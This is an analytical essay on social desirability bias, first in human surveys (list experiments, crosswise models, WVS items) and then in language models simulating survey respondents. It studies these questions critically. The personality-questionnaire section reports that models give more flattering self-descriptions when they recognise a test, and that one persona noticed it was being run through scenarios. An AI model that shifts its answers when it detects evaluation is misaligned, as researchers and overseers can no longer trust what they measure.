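However, the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the coin toss. When the interviewers asked about an earlier practice toss, 65% of those who answered reported heads. If the toss for the real question had been equally skewed, the same answers would imply a "no" vote of 90%. Rosenfeld and colleagues get 55% under a different assumption about these respondents.

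The coin toss may also have protected respondents less than it seemed to. Anyone who tossed heads or had voted for the amendment was supposed to say "yes", so a "no" revealed that the person had not voted for it, which was what people were hiding.

People who ignored the coin would also have distorted the estimate. Even if nobody became more honest, the formula would still give about 63% if a little over half of respondents ignored the coin and answered as they would have if asked directly. So many people probably didn't ignore it, but a smaller number could explain part of the method's apparent accuracy.

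The size of the bias in Mississippi is not typical either, because Rosenfeld and colleagues chose counties where they expected more people to hide their vote. These counties had more "no" votes than their support for the Republican candidate for governor would predict.

### False positives

Most studies have no official result to compare with, so researchers usually assume that the method producing more admissions gets more honest answers. This assumption holds only if nobody falsely admits to anything, but people who misread the instructions or answer at random can make false admissions.

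Höglinger and Diekmann tested this with 1,685 members of a German online panel. Alongside ordinary health questions, they asked about two conditions that almost nobody in Germany has: a transplanted organ and Chagas disease, a tropical infection. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplanted organ and 2 of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise model gave estimates of 8% and 5%. Its estimate of excessive drinking was also 12 points higher than the one from direct questioning, which many earlier studies would have counted as a success.

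Random answering can produce such errors. If a fraction *r* of people tick "same" or "different" at random, the crosswise estimate becomes (1 − *r*)π + *r*/2. If nobody has a trait and 16% of people answer at random, the estimate is 8%. Random answering would also shrink the estimated differences between countries. If the true shares were 10% and 50% and a fifth of respondents in each country answered at random, the estimates would be 18% and 50%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 32.

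Höglinger and Diekmann could attribute only part of the error to causes such as people speeding through the instructions. They also compared crosswise answers about school qualifications with what the same people had reported earlier. The crosswise model misclassified 7% of people as lacking a qualification they had, but errors in the other direction almost cancelled this out, so the overall estimate looked accurate. The Mississippi study could check only totals, so it would have missed such errors.

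In *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann repeated the test with 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss panel. Crosswise estimates reached 15% for traits that practically nobody has. List experiments did better, with no false positives in five of six tests.

Other studies that Wolter and Diekmann review are less favourable to list experiments. In one, a list produced an estimate that 12% of respondents had received a dinner invitation from the prime minister of Singapore. In another, which used turnout records from London and New Zealand, lists led more real voters to report that they had not voted.

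Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, compared crosswise and direct estimates for 141 items and found an average difference of about 4.9 points. For a rare trait, random answers from a tenth of respondents would produce a difference of that size.

### Thirty years of list experiments

The strongest evidence on how much people hide comes from 264 list experiments, published and unpublished, that Blair and colleagues collected through 2017. In each, researchers also asked the question directly and expected people to overstate or understate a view or behaviour. The average bias was 12 points where researchers expected overstatement and 3.5 points where they expected understatement. The table gives the direct estimate minus the list estimate, so a positive number means people overstated the view or behaviour when asked directly.

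| Subject | Expected direction | Average bias, in points | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated | +14.2 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Understated | −8 | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | Understated | −8.4 | 19 |
| Voting | Overstated | +7 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | +4 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | −1 | 12 |
| Negative attitudes to gay people | Understated | −1.0 | 16 |
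| Positive attitudes to gay people | Overstated | −1.8 | 5 |

*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects several figures in the article's text, leaves its table of averages unchanged.

The near-zero results for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues. They caution that list experiments are too noisy to establish that a bias is zero, and conclude only that average biases as large as 10 or 15 points are unlikely on most topics. Opposite biases could also cancel out in the averages, because people hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others.

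For a national survey of ordinary size, a small bias may not be worth removing. According to the corrected figures, a list experiment with 1,000 people is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. Of the 264 experiments, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

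### Support for authoritarian governments

The 2012–13 WVS recorded 93% support for the central government in China. Subtracting the average overstatement of 14.2 points would leave 79%. Blair and colleagues expect the true bias to fall between 4.5 and 23.9 points for about half of such questions. A bias in that range would put real support between about 69% and 89%, still a majority.

The effect on comparisons is larger. If 50% of people in a democracy supported their government and said so freely, the WVS would show a 43-point gap between that country and China, and the average bias would account for about a third of it.

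### Attitudes to homosexuality

According to Equaldex's *Justifiability of homosexuality*, the World Values Survey asks people to rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10, the same scale it uses for wife-beating. The socially approved answer about homosexuality differs greatly between countries, so social desirability bias may affect comparisons between them even if it averages close to zero across countries.

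Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017), in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*, studied a large but unrepresentative online sample in the United States. People questioned with a "veiled" method, a form of list experiment, were 67% more likely to disapprove of an openly gay manager than people asked directly. According to Towleroad's *New Study Finds Polls May Underestimate Anti-Gay Attitudes, Size of LGBT Population* (2013), disapproval was 16% when people were asked directly and 27% with the veiled method. People questioned with the veiled method were also 71% more likely to say that employers should be legally allowed to reject applicants because of their sexual orientation.

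The same method increased the share of people who described themselves as not heterosexual from 11% to 19%. So some Americans in this sample were hiding disapproval of gay people, which went against a norm of tolerance, and some were hiding that they were not heterosexual, which went against a norm of being straight. The method made no significant difference on seven of eight harmless questions, so false positives probably don't explain most of the result.

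In *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, Listo, Muñoz and Sansone (2025) asked a nationally representative online sample in Chile about working with gay people. They estimate that people understated their discomfort by 15 to 23 points. The bias appeared even without an interviewer, as it did in the Chinese web survey on support for the regime.

These results are compatible with the near-zero average in the meta-analysis, because the results of the experiments behind that average vary widely. Blair and colleagues would expect the true bias on a new question of this kind to lie between −22 and +20 points, so the average is a poor guide to the bias in any particular country.

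When people hide their views, the WVS probably exaggerates the difference between tolerant and intolerant countries. Suppose 80% of people in a tolerant country express acceptance but only 65% feel it, while in a country where acceptance is risky, 15% express it and 20% feel it. The survey would show a gap of 65 points, but the real gap would be 45. The Chilean and American results support the figures for the tolerant country, but those for the less tolerant one are a guess. People there may be reporting their views accurately, in which case the real gap would be 50 points, still smaller than the survey shows.

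### Violence against women

Blair and colleagues give no separate average for attitudes to violence against women, so the likely bias in the WVS question about wife-beating is harder to judge. But the gap between countries is large enough that even a noisy method could test it. In the WVS files, 13% of Americans and 53% of Filipinos gave an answer other than "never". If Americans and Filipinos privately held the same views, the biases in their answers would have to differ by 40 points to produce this gap, nearly three times the largest average in the meta-analysis.

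A researcher could add "A man is sometimes justified in beating his wife" to a list of harmless statements and ask people only how many they agree with. A husband in the room would hear just a number, so his wife could answer more freely. With samples the size of the WVS's (about 2,600 people in the United States and 1,200 in the Philippines), the standard error on the difference between the countries would be roughly 6 points. That is precise enough to confirm a gap of 40 points or to show that half of it came from biased answers, but usually not to detect a real difference of 10 points.

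A list experiment would also discard the ten-point scale. It could estimate how many Filipinos think wife-beating is ever justified, but it could not distinguish an answer of 2 from an answer of 10. It therefore would not provide the human standard deviation needed to calculate dispersion retention.

Surveys can avoid this problem by changing how people give their answers. Blair and colleagues describe surveys in which respondents listened to recorded questions through headphones or answered from behind a screen. These methods hide answers from bystanders, and sometimes from the interviewer, without adding noise. They offer little protection from a government that can obtain the records later, but for a question about wife-beating, the people in the room probably matter more.

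## Personality questionnaires: do models try to look good?

Much of the research on whether language models favor socially desirable answers uses personality questionnaires, because it is fairly clear which answers people approve of. The standard questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood). People generally think better of those who score low on neuroticism and high on the other four.

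### Answers that change when the test is recognisable

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-statement Big Five questionnaire with a five-point scale. They varied the number of statements in each prompt and started a new conversation for every prompt, so a model that received one statement at a time had little sign that it was taking a test. When GPT-4 received 20 statements at a time, its scores on all five traits were more desirable than when it received one at a time. For example, neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and agreeableness rose from 3.64 to 4.41. The shift averaged 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 88% of the population.

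All eight models shifted in the desirable direction when the number of statements rose from one to ten:

| Model | Average shift, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 1.06 |

Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models are more biased toward socially desirable answers. Size can't explain why Llama 3 was more biased than Llama 2, because both versions had 70 billion parameters. The cause is more likely a change in the training text or in post-training.

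Other studies of model size have less consistent results. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), larger versions of Google's Flan-PaLM gave more desirable answers on one Big Five questionnaire but not on another. Tosato, Lemay and colleagues found in *LLMs and Personalities* that larger models gave more desirable answers when prompted to act as an assistant, but that results for other personas were unpredictable. Simulated survey respondents are personas other than the assistant, so the trend may not hold for them.

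The shift toward desirable answers seems to depend on whether a model can identify the test. Given five randomly chosen statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%, and both shifted less than GPT-4. Salecha and colleagues also gave GPT-4 one statement per prompt and told it that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its answers became more desirable, by about as much as when they presented five statements together.

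A persona prompt may not hide the test from the model. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a model playing a sceptical character who remarked on being put through a "lightning round" of scenarios. This is an anecdote from one run, and the test was easier to spot because earlier questions stayed in the conversation.

### Agreement and empty answers

Salecha and colleagues tested whether a habit of agreeing with statements explained the shift toward desirable scores. They rewrote the questionnaire in two versions, one with only positive statements and one with only reversed statements, which contained negations. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.15 human standard deviations on the positive version and 0.54 on the reversed one. Agreeing with reversed statements makes a score less desirable, so a habit of agreeing can't have produced the 0.54 shift.

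If the two effects add up, desirability contributes about 0.85 standard deviations and agreement about 0.3. This split is rough, because the original mixture of statements should then have given a shift between 0.54 and 1.15, but it gave about 1.2. Paraphrasing the statements or changing their order made little difference.

A larger problem is that answers to isolated statements may contain little information. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 tuned models a 300-statement questionnaire, one statement at a time. People who agree more with statements like "I worry about things" tend to agree less with statements like "I keep my cool", but models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. The correlation between average agreement with the two kinds was −0.82 across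 people and +0.68 across models. Five models gave the same number to every statement. Across the five traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to a preference for one end of the scale regardless of content, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

This affects how to read Salecha and colleagues' baseline. GPT-4's scores with one statement per prompt ranged from 2.87 to 3.64, close to the scale's midpoint of 3. Perhaps these answers were partly uninformative, and adding statements gave the model enough context to produce a coherent character that happened to be pleasant. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey doesn't rule this out, because that also adds context.

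O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found similar shifts outside personality testing. Four OpenAI models answered questionnaires about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle as "a random member of the public". In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, showing all the questions together made the answers significantly more desirable. On drinking, GPT-4o barely changed and GPT-4o mini reported more alcohol use.

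All 14 significant shifts brought the scores closer to published human averages. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, while the general-population average is about 3. O'Malley warns against formal comparisons with these averages, which come from particular populations and may themselves contain desirability bias. Still, a more desirable answer may also be more accurate, and comparing answers to two prompts can't show whether it is without a human benchmark.

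### Honest and look-good instructions

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) created 50 synthetic personas with known Big Five profiles. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer personality questionnaires as each persona. One prompt told the persona to answer as honestly as possible, and another told it to give a really good impression.

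The models responded to the same 60 statements in two formats. In the ordinary format, they rated each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). In the forced-choice format, they chose which statement in each of 30 pairs described the persona better, and by how much. The paired statements concerned different traits but were about equally desirable, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", or "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself".

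On a rating scale, a model can make a persona look good by giving a 7 to both respect and calmness. In a matched pair, rating one as more accurate means rating the other as less accurate. Neither choice looks better, so the main reason to choose is the persona's own traits. Counting these choices would not allow comparisons between personas, because every gain for one trait is a loss for another. Okada and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates each persona's five trait scores from the pattern of comparisons.

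To measure the effect of the look-good instruction, they took each persona's score under that instruction and subtracted its score under the honest one. They then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

*d* = average of (look-good score − honest score) / standard deviation of (look-good score − honest score)

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive *d* always means a more desirable score. This *d* depends on how consistent the shift is across personas, whereas Salecha and colleagues' figures depend on how much people differ. If scores rose by an average of 0.5 and the rises had a standard deviation of 0.1, *d* would be 5. A large *d* can therefore reflect a modest shift that was nearly the same for every persona.

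Nine models and five traits gave 45 comparisons for each format. The instruction to look good produced a significant shift in all 45 on the rating scale, but in only 4 with forced choice. However, with 50 personas and a correction for the many comparisons, *d* had to reach about 0.5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues treat anything above 0.2 as more than negligible, and some models still had shifts of that size with forced choice.

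Forced choice also recovered the assigned personas less well than ratings did. Under honest instructions, the correlation between assigned and estimated traits was generally lower, though it stayed at 0.5 or higher for most models. This may be partly because forced choice produced only 30 answers instead of 60.

### What matched pairs can miss

Matching makes some kinds of exaggeration harder to detect. In all 30 pairs, both statements describe the better end of their traits or both describe the worse end. If a model made a persona more agreeable, conscientious and calm by the same amount, both statements in each pair would fit the persona better, or both would fit it worse, and the answers might barely change. A stable forced-choice score could therefore mean that the model stopped exaggerating or that it exaggerated both traits in each pair equally.

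Pairing a good statement with a bad one would reveal more about a persona's overall level, but it would also make the desirable answer easy to pick again. In simulations, Bäckström and Björklund (2023, *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*) found that long forced-choice questionnaires with such mixed pairs recover the same information as ratings, including desirability bias. They recommend wording the statements more neutrally instead.

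The same limitation would apply to values surveys. If a researcher paired wife-beating with another action that people disapprove of equally, the answers could show which of the two a simulated Kenyan tolerates more. They would show much less about how much that person tolerates either one, which is what the WVS question measures.

### Default answers and the role of training

The look-good experiment, like the faking experiments with people, shows only that models can shift their answers when told to, which was their task. It doesn't show that they do so by default. The honest condition is also a flawed baseline, because its prompt announced a personality questionnaire too. If the announcement alone makes answers more desirable, as it did for GPT-4, comparing the two conditions misses that part of the bias. The correlation with the assigned personas would also miss it, since adding the same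 amount to every persona's score leaves a correlation unchanged.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports models' default answers to a Big Five questionnaire, given without instructions to impress anyone. GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism on a five-point scale, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 for people. Its extraversion score was 3.10, slightly below the human average, so its answers were not desirable on every trait.

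Such a profile might accurately describe an assistant trained to be careful and polite. But *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that models' self-descriptions poorly predicted their behaviour in tasks on risk-taking, honesty and conformity, among others. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and barely half of those were in the direction expected from people.

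According to Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, Salecha and colleagues think the bias probably comes from the final stage of training, when people choose the responses they prefer. They did not test this. Comparisons of base models with their tuned versions give the idea some support. Han and colleagues compared six such pairs and found higher openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism after tuning, but no significant change in extraversion or conscientiousness, which are also desirable. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models and also found that tuned versions leaned toward desirable traits.

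Comparisons with base models are hard to interpret, though. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, the base version of Google's PaLM gave scores that hardly varied within each trait. On one questionnaire, at least the middle half of its scores for each trait were identical. If a base model barely responds to what its prompts say, tuning could make its profile more desirable partly by making it respond to them.

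These comparisons also measure the effect of all post-training, not safety training alone. Safety training is not an obvious cause of the personality results, because admitting to worry or shyness harms nobody. Raters who prefer a calm, friendly assistant could produce the same profile. Meta trained Llama 2's chat version partly on human preferences about safety, yet it shifted least of the eight models that Salecha and colleagues tested. This is only one model, but it is evidence against a simple link between safety training and the size of the shift.

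### Desirable according to whom?

To match the statements in each pair, Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was for "an adult person", with no country named. The two models agreed almost perfectly. On a separate list of 100 English adjectives, each model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. These results support using the ratings as a summary of one general norm, but the paired statements may not be equally desirable in other cultures. For example, if people in one culture value "Carry out my plans" much more than "Am concerned about others", they would easily see which answer looks better. Okada and colleagues recommend collecting new ratings for new languages and cultures.

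Research on opinions has also used a single norm. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, simulated American survey respondents and found that the simulated answers to sensitive political questions leaned toward the desirable options more than real people's did. Because this study had human answers for comparison, it is better evidence of a default bias than the personality tests are. But on every question with a clear desirable answer, that answer was also more common on the political left, so the bias could be partly political. Chapala and colleagues again used one set of labels for three Western populations outside the United States.

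People in countries with different norms may be similarly inclined to give socially desirable answers. Smith, Smith and Seymour (1993), in *Social Desirability of Personality Items as a Predictor of Endorsement*, found that Turkish students were as likely as American students to describe themselves in socially desirable terms. The two groups may still differ in which traits they admire.

*Study Protocol on Intentional Distortion in Personality Assessment* (Van Geert, Orhon and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan to account for different norms across countries. About 250 people in each of the United Kingdom, Serbia and Turkey would rate how desirable each statement was for a job applicant, and each country would get its own pairs of statements matched on those ratings. A similar design could test whether a model playing a Turkish persona shifts its answers toward Turkish norms or toward the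 same norm as a British persona.

The ratings would have to come from people in each country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates of norms in 90 societies with survey answers. In all 12 combinations of model and prompt, the estimates varied less between societies than the survey answers did. Pairs matched on a model's estimates of Turkish norms could therefore look balanced when they are not.

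## What each training stage does to simulated national populations

Comparing a base model with its tuned versions is more informative on questions from national surveys than on personality tests, because we can check the models' answers against those people actually gave. Researchers began making such comparisons with opinion polls in 2023.

### Early comparisons with opinion polls

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 questions from American polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback generally matched American opinion less well than its base models did. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically gave a single option a probability above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within either group. AI21's tuned model,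 however, behaved much like its base models. Every poll respondent was American, so the study could not show whether differences between countries had shrunk.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) compared the answers of only one tuned model with those of people in many countries. The model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The amount of training on human feedback did not strongly affect whose opinions the answers matched.

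When asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of about 74%. Only about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer, roughly the same share as in the United States. Here a tuned model understated the disagreement among Russians and made them look more different from Americans than they are.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine open models at successive stages of training, using 245 questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before tuning, Llama 2's agreement with Nigerians was 2.5 percentage points higher than its agreement with Americans. After tuning, it was 3.5 points lower. Tuning also moved models toward American opinion relative to Jordanian and Chinese opinion, but made no significant difference relative to German or Australian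 opinion.

These prompts named no country, so the answers show which opinions a model gives by default. A model's default answers might move toward American opinion while the model still portrays Nigerians accurately when a prompt asks it to answer as a Nigerian.

### Simulating twelve countries

Ziaei tested how well models portray individual people, using 10,000 pairs of a WVS respondent and a question. For each pair, Ziaei described the respondent to the model in about 60 words and asked for that person's answer as a single number. The descriptions gave age, sex, country and religion, as well as how traditional the person was, how far they valued self-expression over security, how much they trusted others and how active they were in community life.

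The respondents came from 12 countries. Ziaei classifies five of them (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) as WEIRD, meaning Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The other seven are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The test consisted of six questions about the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders than women, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable.

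The main measure is dispersion retention, the ratio of simulated to human spread within each country. A ratio of 1 means the simulated spread matches the human spread.

Two other measures help interpret it. Accuracy is how often the simulated answer exactly matches the real respondent's. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of scale points the simulated answers would have to move to reproduce the human distribution, so it reflects errors in both the average and the spread.

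In the main test, each model gave its most probable answer to every prompt, so simulated people from the same country could give different answers only if their descriptions differed.

### Spread at each stage

The table shows the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 at each training stage, starting with its Llama 3.1 base. The last row is a version Ziaei made by further tuning the DPO model on WVS answers.

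| Stage | Accuracy | Retention, all countries | Retention, WEIRD | Retention, other countries | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 DPO, tuned on WVS answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

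SFT cut the spread by half, which accounted for nearly all the loss from general post-training. DPO restored a little of it, and reinforcement learning then removed most of that gain. Refusals can't explain the drop, because every reply from the Tulu 3 models contained a usable number.

SFT also reduced variation more for the seven non-WEIRD countries than for the WEIRD ones. For WEIRD countries, the base model's answers varied about 20% more than people's and the SFT model's about 20% less, so the size of the error stayed about the same. For the other seven, the error grew from 22% too much variation to 57% too little.

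This gap between the two groups of countries does not appear in every model. It was at most 0.08 for Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller chat model. How much spread is lost also depends on how a model is tuned. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct kept 0.71 of the human spread, compared with 0.60 for the final Tulu 3 model, which was tuned from the same family of base models.

Some of the drop at SFT may come from the change in prompts. The base model received a bare profile and question to complete, while the tuned models received a chat prompt telling them to answer exactly as the person would. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite earlier evidence that chat formatting can itself reduce the variety of a model's output. Ziaei did not test the base and tuned models on the same prompt, so we can't tell how much the change contributed.

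### Whether the base model's spread is real disagreement

People who share a description often disagree, so even a perfect predictor could not recover all the human spread from descriptions alone. To estimate how much it could recover, Ziaei grouped WVS respondents whose descriptions matched except for small differences in age, and measured how much the groups' average answers varied. A predictor that always gave each group's average answer would have a dispersion retention of about 0.31.

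The base model's answers varied four times as much as that, so it must have either exaggerated how much the described people differ or varied its answers for reasons unrelated to people's views. This is consistent with its accuracy, which was 50.3%, compared with 52.6% for always giving the most common answer to each question.

Yet the base model also had the lowest Wasserstein distance of any model in the study, meaning that it reproduced each country's overall mixture of answers relatively well. It was poor at predicting which people gave which answers, missing by 1.12 points on average, compared with 0.93 for the SFT model. A researcher who wants a national distribution rather than individual predictions might still reasonably prefer the base model to the SFT model.

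*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, found a similar trade-off. Tuned models did better than base models on questions where people mostly agree, but worse where people disagree most. Some of the spread in answers that tuning removes is therefore error, particularly on questions with a dominant answer, but some resembles real disagreement.

### Further tuning on survey answers

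Ziaei next tried to improve the simulations by tuning models on WVS answers to 15 other questions. For Tulu 3, the training data paired each respondent's own answer, as the preferred one, with another person's different answer to the same question, as the rejected one.

Survey tuning raised accuracy by 8.2 points but lowered dispersion retention from 0.64 to 0.50. Retention was only 0.11 for Nigeria, 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.25 for Kenya, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the five WEIRD countries. Although the simulated distributions became narrower, they moved closer to the human ones overall, with the Wasserstein distance falling from 0.69 to 0.55. Survey tuning may well therefore have made national averages more accurate.

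A separate experiment with Qwen shows how training can narrow answers even when no one judges them for harm. Ziaei used reinforcement learning to reward each answer based on how common it was among people from the same country. If 60% of a country's respondents answer 1 and 40% answer 5, an answer of 1 gets the full reward and an answer of 5 gets two-thirds of it, so a model maximizes its reward by always answering 1. Qwen's accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, while its retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

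However, survey tuning does not always narrow answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), four models came within 10% of the human level of diversity after training on roughly 3,000 examples.

The survey-tuned model's answers for Nigerians, Ethiopians and Kenyans varied less than even the descriptions of these people could explain. Ziaei argues that the model therefore did not use information in the descriptions, but I don't think this follows. Suppose that 70% of religious Nigerians and 55% of less religious ones would answer 1 to a question. The two groups' average answers may differ, but 1 is the most common answer in both, so a model that always gives the most common answer will show no spread even if it represents both groups correctly.

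#### Raising the temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most probable answer. At a temperature of 0 the model always gives its most probable answer, and at 1 it picks each answer as often as its probabilities imply. If a model gave the answer "1" a probability of 60% for every simulated Kenyan, it would choose that answer for all of them at a temperature of 0, but for only about 60% of them at a temperature of 1.

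Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the survey-tuned Tulu 3 model's answers and moved retention from 0.50 to 0.51. The same increase changed 7.1% of answers from a survey-tuned version of Qwen and raised its retention from 0.62 to 0.65. Both models therefore gave nearly all their probability to one answer for each simulated person, much as text-davinci-003 had done on American polls.

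Ziaei ran this test only on survey-tuned models, so taking the most probable answer each time could still explain some of the earlier drop from 1.22 to 0.59.

#### Mixing two models

Ziaei also tried sending a random 5% of prompts to the original Qwen model and the other 95% to the survey-tuned Tulu 3 model. On a held-out part of the test set, this raised retention from 0.51 to 0.62 and lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

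But dispersion retention can rise even when the simulation recovers no real disagreement. Suppose every simulated Nigerian answers 1 to the wife-beating question, and a researcher replaces 5% of the answers with random numbers from 1 to 10. The standard deviation would rise from zero to about 1.17. Nigerians' real answers have a standard deviation of 1.99, so retention would rise to 0.59, although the random numbers contain no information about Nigeria. The small fall in the Wasserstein distance, from 0.54 to 0.51, is somewhat better evidence that mixing helped.

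### The wife-beating question

The survey-tuned Tulu 3 model answered 1, "never justifiable", to the domestic violence question for all 1,544 people it simulated from 11 countries. The WVS did not ask the question in Great Britain. In the survey, Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95, and Nigerians' averaged 2.23. People may hide their views on domestic violence from interviewers, but the recorded answers still varied within both countries.

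This result is unusual because it shows both kinds of flattening. The disagreement within each country disappeared, and so did the 1.2-point gap between Kenya and Nigeria. For the other five questions, Ziaei doesn't report how far apart the simulated national averages were, so we can't tell whether the differences between countries shrank on those questions too.

GPT-4o also answered 1 for everyone. Ziaei concludes that the survey-tuned model had learned the socially desirable answer, which DPO's preference signal reinforces. This is doubtful because the preferred answers in the survey tuning came from real respondents, and the tuning did not include the wife-beating question. Qwen went through the same kind of survey tuning and kept a spread of 1.02. The Tulu 3 model's answers may already have been uniform before the survey tuning, but Ziaei gives no results for this question at the earlier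 stages.

A simpler explanation is that the models may have always guessed the most common answer, which would produce the same 1,544 replies. Both GPT-4o and the survey-tuned Tulu 3 model were right 79% of the time on this question, so about 79% of the real respondents had answered 1, the approved answer.

The other questions help to separate these explanations. The table gives dispersion retention for each question, averaged over countries.

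| Question | GPT-4o | Tulu 3, survey-tuned | Qwen, original | Qwen, survey-tuned with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of family | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Men make better political leaders | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Confidence in religious institutions | 1.09 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| Confidence in the government | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
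| Wife-beating is justifiable | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.02 |

GPT-4o's answers kept the full human spread on women's leadership and most of it on homosexuality, but they narrowed on wife-beating. They lost nearly all their spread on the importance of family, a harmless question on which about 90% of people agree. If pressure toward approved answers were the main cause, the answers should have narrowed most on leadership, homosexuality and wife-beating. Guessing the most common answer explains the results on family and wife-beating equally well.

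The questions on leadership and homosexuality were easier to simulate than the others, though, because Ziaei's descriptions included a summary of each person's values that the WVS calculates partly from their answers to those two questions. This gave the model a hint about how people's answers differed, which probably helped it preserve the spread of answers.

The original Qwen model's answers on wife-beating had a high spread, but only 18.5% of them were right. Ziaei calls this version "unaligned", but it is a chat model that its developers had already tuned. After survey tuning with DPO, it was right 62.8% of the time, still less often than a model that always answers 1.

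#### Asking GPT-4o for disagreement

Ziaei tried two other prompts on GPT-4o with a smaller set of 2,130 pairs. One told the model to answer as a randomly drawn person matching the description, and not to give the most typical or most socially acceptable answer. With this prompt and the temperature raised to 1, retention on the wife-beating question rose from 0.00 to only 0.37.

The other prompt asked for the probability of every answer on the scale, and Ziaei then drew one answer at random from those probabilities. This raised retention on wife-beating to 1.02. GPT-4o could therefore represent disagreement on this question, even though its answers showed none when it had to choose a single number. But the same prompt gave a retention of 2.02 on the importance of family, about twice the real disagreement, and overall accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%. Some of the spread on wife-beating may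 come from a tendency to give every option some probability.

### Whether safety training is responsible

Most of the loss happened at SFT, so the contents of the SFT data matter. Tulu 3's published SFT data contains about 939,000 examples, of which roughly 111,000, or 12%, come from collections meant to teach safe behaviour. These include refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless requests that look dangerous. Nearly half of the full dataset is mathematics and programming.

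Safety examples make up 12% of the SFT data, which is enough to have an effect, but that share is no reason to blame them over the other 88%. Any SFT example teaches a model to give one definite reply to a prompt. An example that solves an equation may teach this just as well as one that refuses to explain how to make a weapon.

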